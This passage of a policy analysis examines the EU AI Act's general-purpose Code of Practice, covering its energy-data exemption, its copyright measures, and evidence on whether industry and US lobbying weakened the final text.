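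WITNESS praised the Code for requiring regular independent red-teaming (adversarial testing) and third-party audits, but in the same statement it regretted the lack of a stronger requirement for third-party evaluation. These remarks are hard to reconcile, and the second is closer to the Code's text. The Code requires external tests of models, with exceptions for similarly safe models and unavailable evaluators, but it does not require a general audit of whether a company keeps its commitments. The closest provision is an outside security review, which a signatory should obtain if its own expertise is inadequate.

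WITNESS had also hoped the Code would help people tell real material from AI-generated material. The safety chapter mentions watermarks and metadata only as optional aids for monitoring how people use a model. It does not require providers to make generated content recognisable.

### The dispute over energy data

The form's item on energy consumption led to a formal complaint. The AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*). The Code exempts them in some circumstances when they lack the data. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, called the exemption a violation of the law. He wanted the Commission to correct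 it when assessing whether the Code was adequate.

The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole and could not amend it. Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that the exemption made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, October 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

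Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). She asked the Commission to answer the specific concerns about energy and clarify why it believed it could not assess individual parts of the Code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

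The European Ombudswoman closed her inquiry on 8 October 2026. Her office's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) encouraged the Commission to act but did not order it to change the Code. Lagodinsky's legal point is still a good one. Because the Act accepts estimates, a missing measurement is a weak reason to report nothing. Reliable estimates need an agreed method, however, and the Commission has consulted developers and their suppliers on a framework for measuring AI's energy consumption.

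### The five copyright measures

EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. The Code's copyright chapter sets out five measures for applying this rule.

The first requires a signatory to set out its copyright policy in a single document and to make particular people or teams responsible for carrying it out. The Code encourages, but does not require, signatories to publish a summary of the policy.

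Under the second measure, signatories' web crawlers may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. Signatories must also exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. An EU website is to link to the official lists. This gives companies a clear rule, but it does not cover pirate sites that no court or authority has recognised as such.

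Under the third measure, crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated visitors should avoid. The site's owner controls the file, so it is of little use to a photographer whose picture appears on someone else's site. A notice attached to the picture would be better. But signatories need to obey other kinds of notice only if a European or international standards body has adopted them, or if they are state of the art, widely used by rightsholders, and generally agreed in talks that the EU is to facilitate.

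Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and let affected rightsholders sign up for automatic updates. The Code encourages signatories that run search engines to ensure that opting out of AI training does not directly harm a site's place in the search index. Because this is not a firm commitment, publishers who depend on search traffic may hesitate to opt out.

The fourth measure requires signatories to take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. Providers of open-source models need only warn users in the documentation that such uses are prohibited.

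The last measure gives rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain that a signatory has broken its commitments. The signatory must handle complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", whereas requests from downstream providers have a fixed deadline. The signatory judges complaints about its own conduct, but rightsholders can still go to court.

The second and third measures apply only when a signatory crawls the web itself or has someone else do it. If it trains on data that another party has already scraped, the chapter leaves the matter to ordinary copyright law. A company could therefore follow both measures and still train on works whose owners had opted out.

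WITNESS approved of the copyright chapter, in particular its commitments to respect opt-outs and its channels for complaints. The text supports that praise with respect to a signatory's own crawling. In March, WITNESS had worried that the Code might encourage developers to manage rights with metadata standards such as C2PA, which records where content came from. C2PA was not designed for that purpose, and WITNESS feared for people's privacy. The final version of the chapter does not mention C2PA, but it gives metadata attached to a work as an example of a valid opt-out, so the talks on new standards could still lead to the use WITNESS warned against.

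## Did industry and US pressure weaken the Code?

The charge that lobbying weakened the Code combines three claims: that companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else, that companies and the US government asked for weaker rules, and that the text changed because they asked. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, makes the fullest case for all three. The evidence for the first two claims is good, but the third is much harder to show, and the investigation came out more than two months before the final text.

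### Access to the drafters

The investigators interviewed insiders and read confidential lobby papers. They found that more than 1,000 parties had expressed interest in taking part and that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations. Only model providers had dedicated workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen of the companies reportedly invited, nearly half the total, were from the United States, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. European developers such as Mistral AI were also invited, according to the same list.

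The other 350 or so organisations had working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said they could react to other speakers only with emojis. Deadlines to request a speaking slot on a document sometimes passed before anyone had seen it. The organisers had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops, but insiders said they did not.

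Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one after the third draft, but according to van der Geest, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Other groups stayed because they feared that the text would be even weaker without them.

Companies saw the balance differently. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. CCIA Europe, a trade body for large technology companies, pointed out that providers were the main subjects of the Code but made up only 5 per cent of the interest groups involved, as Haeck (2025) reported in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*. Both compared numbers of participants, which is a poor measure of influence when a minority can talk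 to the drafters directly and the majority votes on questions. The investigators counted invitations but not speaking time, so they could not say how much more the chairs heard from providers.

The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could contribute "through the same channels", Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to reconcile with workshops to which only providers were invited. A better defence is that the AI Act gives providers a more prominent role than civil society, and that providers know best what they can carry out. Even Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a critic of the final text, told the investigators that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

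### The consultants

The investigators also alleged a conflict of interest. The Commission had hired three outside organisations to support the AI Office during the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover:

- Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had chosen it to help introduce the Copilot assistant in French companies. It won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, when it was already working on the Code.
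- Intellera belongs to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.
- CEPS had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can influence its research priorities.

Insiders said the consultants mainly organised meetings and handled communications, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This work on comments is the most sensitive of their tasks, because a summary can determine which objections the drafters notice. The investigators gave no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be problematic "from a political, democratic or representative point of view".

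In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, saying the Commission had not responded to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). Their complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups wanted the Commission to reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest, and that the Ombudsman had already warned about such contracts in a 2020 case.

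The Ombudswoman does not seem to have published a decision on this complaint. In spring 2026 she listed three ongoing AI inquiries, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concerned AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess EU funding bids, and gaps between the AI Act and the Code. The inquiry into the Code that she closed in October 2026 was about energy data, not consultants. The conflict-of-interest allegation therefore remains unproven, although the business ties behind it are well documented.

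### The last months before publication

A more serious charge about access concerns the period after March, when participants had sent in their final comments and the chairs were finishing the text in private. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published on 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version. Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until 2025, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society.

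They did not name the companies or explain how they knew. Members of the European Parliament made a similar claim in July, writing that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft while the Parliament was not consulted. WITNESS also complained of a "closed-doors process conducted with industry". These accounts agree, but they may rest on the same information. If the accounts are right, this access mattered more than the workshops, because providers could react to wording that nobody else could see.

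### What companies and the US government asked for

In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter criticising the third draft. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported on 25 April that the Mission did not want the EU to adopt the Code in its current form. Haeck's report, based on the letter, quoted the Mission's objection that several elements of the Code "are not found in the AI Act" and its request for changes "to better enable AI innovation". US companies had already made similar objections.

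In its letter, the Mission also asked the EU to pause the whole AI Act until it had dealt with American concerns, according to one unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter, and Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that the Commission would go ahead with the Code.

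In a confidential paper, Meta had earlier called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU. Google and Microsoft had sent papers to member states arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. They also asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. A representative of an AI governance nonprofit told the investigators that companies had opposed external evaluation and measures to reduce risk, but that this was "nothing compared to" their opposition on copyright.

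*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, also responds to the second draft and makes more detailed demands. It asks that only "reasonable efforts" be required on rights reservations and dataset checks. It opposes compulsory third-party risk assessments on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets and cause bottlenecks. It also criticises the public reporting requirements as excessive and asks for less detail on computing power and energy use.

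By the summer, European business leaders were also calling for a two-year pause in the AI Act. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, linked the European debate about a pause to fears of falling behind a less regulated United States. Andrews reported that the Commission refused to pause the Act. Businesses later got some of the delay they wanted in another part of the Act, when the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. That postponement was part of a simplification drive that, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, followed business complaints about red tape.

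### How the text changed

Five members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, alleged in July 2025 that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes to the final text that removed provisions on public transparency and weakened those on risk assessment and mitigation. In their letter, which Voss posted on LinkedIn, they asked how the Commission could consider due process safeguarded when the Parliament had had no say in such significant changes.

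The documented demands can be compared with the later drafts:

| Demand | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk (Google and Microsoft, early 2025) | The third draft did so in March. The final Code makes providers consider it, but they may rule it out. | Met, then partly reversed |
| Require only "reasonable efforts" when checking datasets for copyright (industry paper, early 2025) | The third draft used this standard for third-party datasets. The final Code has no such check. | Met |
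| Reduce public reporting (industry paper, early 2025) | The final Code requires published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce risk. | Largely met |
| Drop compulsory third-party assessment (industry paper, early 2025) | The final Code requires external evaluation, with two exceptions. | Partly met |
| Ask for less detail on energy use (industry paper, early 2025) | The final Code still asks for energy data, but sometimes excuses providers that lack them. | Partly met |
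| Stay within existing copyright law (industry paper, early 2025) | The final Code includes complaint handling and talks on new opt-out methods. | Went against industry, according to CCIA Europe |
| Suspend the AI Act (US Mission, April 2025; companies, summer 2025) | The general-purpose duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. | Refused |

The closest match between company requests and changes to the Code is on discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked for a specific change, and the next draft contained it. But the drafters read systemic risk narrowly, which gave them their own legal reason for the change, and they could have made it without reading either company's paper. The identical wording in the two papers suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated or used a common source, but it does not show that the drafters followed them.

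Any comparison of this kind is weak because hundreds of organisations commented on the drafts, so almost every change will match somebody's request. The published evidence also comes from the lobby papers that happened to become available, and companies may have made many other requests that failed. Minutes of the provider workshops would be better evidence, because they might show whether a chair had resisted a change before companies pressed for it.

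The overall direction of the changes is stronger evidence than any single match. Corporate Europe Observatory found that between the second and third drafts, obligations became encouragements and firm duties became "reasonable efforts". For example, a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. STM, a trade association of academic publishers, had wanted stronger copyright rules and found "no new gains" in the third draft. STM's *EU Code of Practice for AI companies released as a watered-down draft* blamed the tense global situation and pressure to deregulate. If the drafters had only been correcting mistakes or balancing comments from all sides, more of the changes should have favoured rightsholders and civil society.

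The Commission's political leadership was also moving towards the companies' position. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Henna Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". The drafters were formally independent, but they worked for a Commission that had publicly committed to a lighter text. Corporate pressure therefore probably helped weaken the third draft, either directly or through this political shift.

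The changes in the final months are harder to interpret. Risks to rights regained some of their importance, and parts of the copyright chapter became stricter. But the separate commitment to protect whistleblowers disappeared, and Paul, Weiss found that the Code gave less detail on risk frameworks. The German register paper had not mentioned whistleblowers. Some of the cuts may reflect a wish for a shorter text, or demands that never became public.

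The case that the US government influenced particular provisions is weaker than the case that companies did. The US Mission's letter commented on the third draft, so it cannot have caused the changes in that draft. Earlier American pressure could have contributed. Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris in February that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration had threatened tariffs in response to fines on American technology companies. Fortune (2025) reported that in March, lawmakers who had helped shape the Act were already worried that the Commission was giving way to both the companies and the US government. But no published US government request can be matched to a specific change in the final wording.

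Companies also had leverage without making specific demands, because the Code needed their signatures to be useful. Meta said in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. One civil society participant told the investigators that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was in a stronger position than it realised, since it could make the Code generally valid without the companies' agreement. The Commission did not use that power before the EU abolished it in 2026.

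### The replies

The technology industry was dissatisfied with the final text. In *AI Act* (2025), a statement CCIA Europe issued on the day the Code was published, its policy manager Boniface de Champris called the burden on providers disproportionate, particularly the rules on external evaluations. He thought signatories would be worse off than non-signatories, the opposite of what the Commission had promised. He said the copyright section had "worsened" because of its complaint procedures, requirements for search engines and vague process for developing new opt-outs.

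CCIA Europe was right that the drafters had not simply given companies what they wanted. But some of its examples are mild, such as the search-engine provision, which is only an encouragement. De Champris also acknowledged that the drafters had "streamlined" the safety measures. The Code could have been weakened and still demand more than the industry wanted.

Google was more positive. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began", though it remained worried about copyright, trade secrets and slower approvals. Google had lobbied for changes, and its statement confirms that the text moved in its direction but doesn't explain why.

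Benifei saw gains for both providers and rights. He and McNamara signed the July letter of protest but also welcomed the Code. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they acknowledged the pressure from lobbying and geopolitics but still thought the drafters had balanced the concerns of industry and civil society. These positions are compatible, since a text can be worth signing even if it was finished unfairly.

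The Commission denied favouring anyone, and one of its officials said it had missed the May deadline because participants had asked for longer consultations, as Kroet reported. The chairs do not seem to have answered the lobbying charge directly, but they defended their choices on legal and technical grounds. When the Code came out, Virkkunen urged providers to sign it, describing it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".
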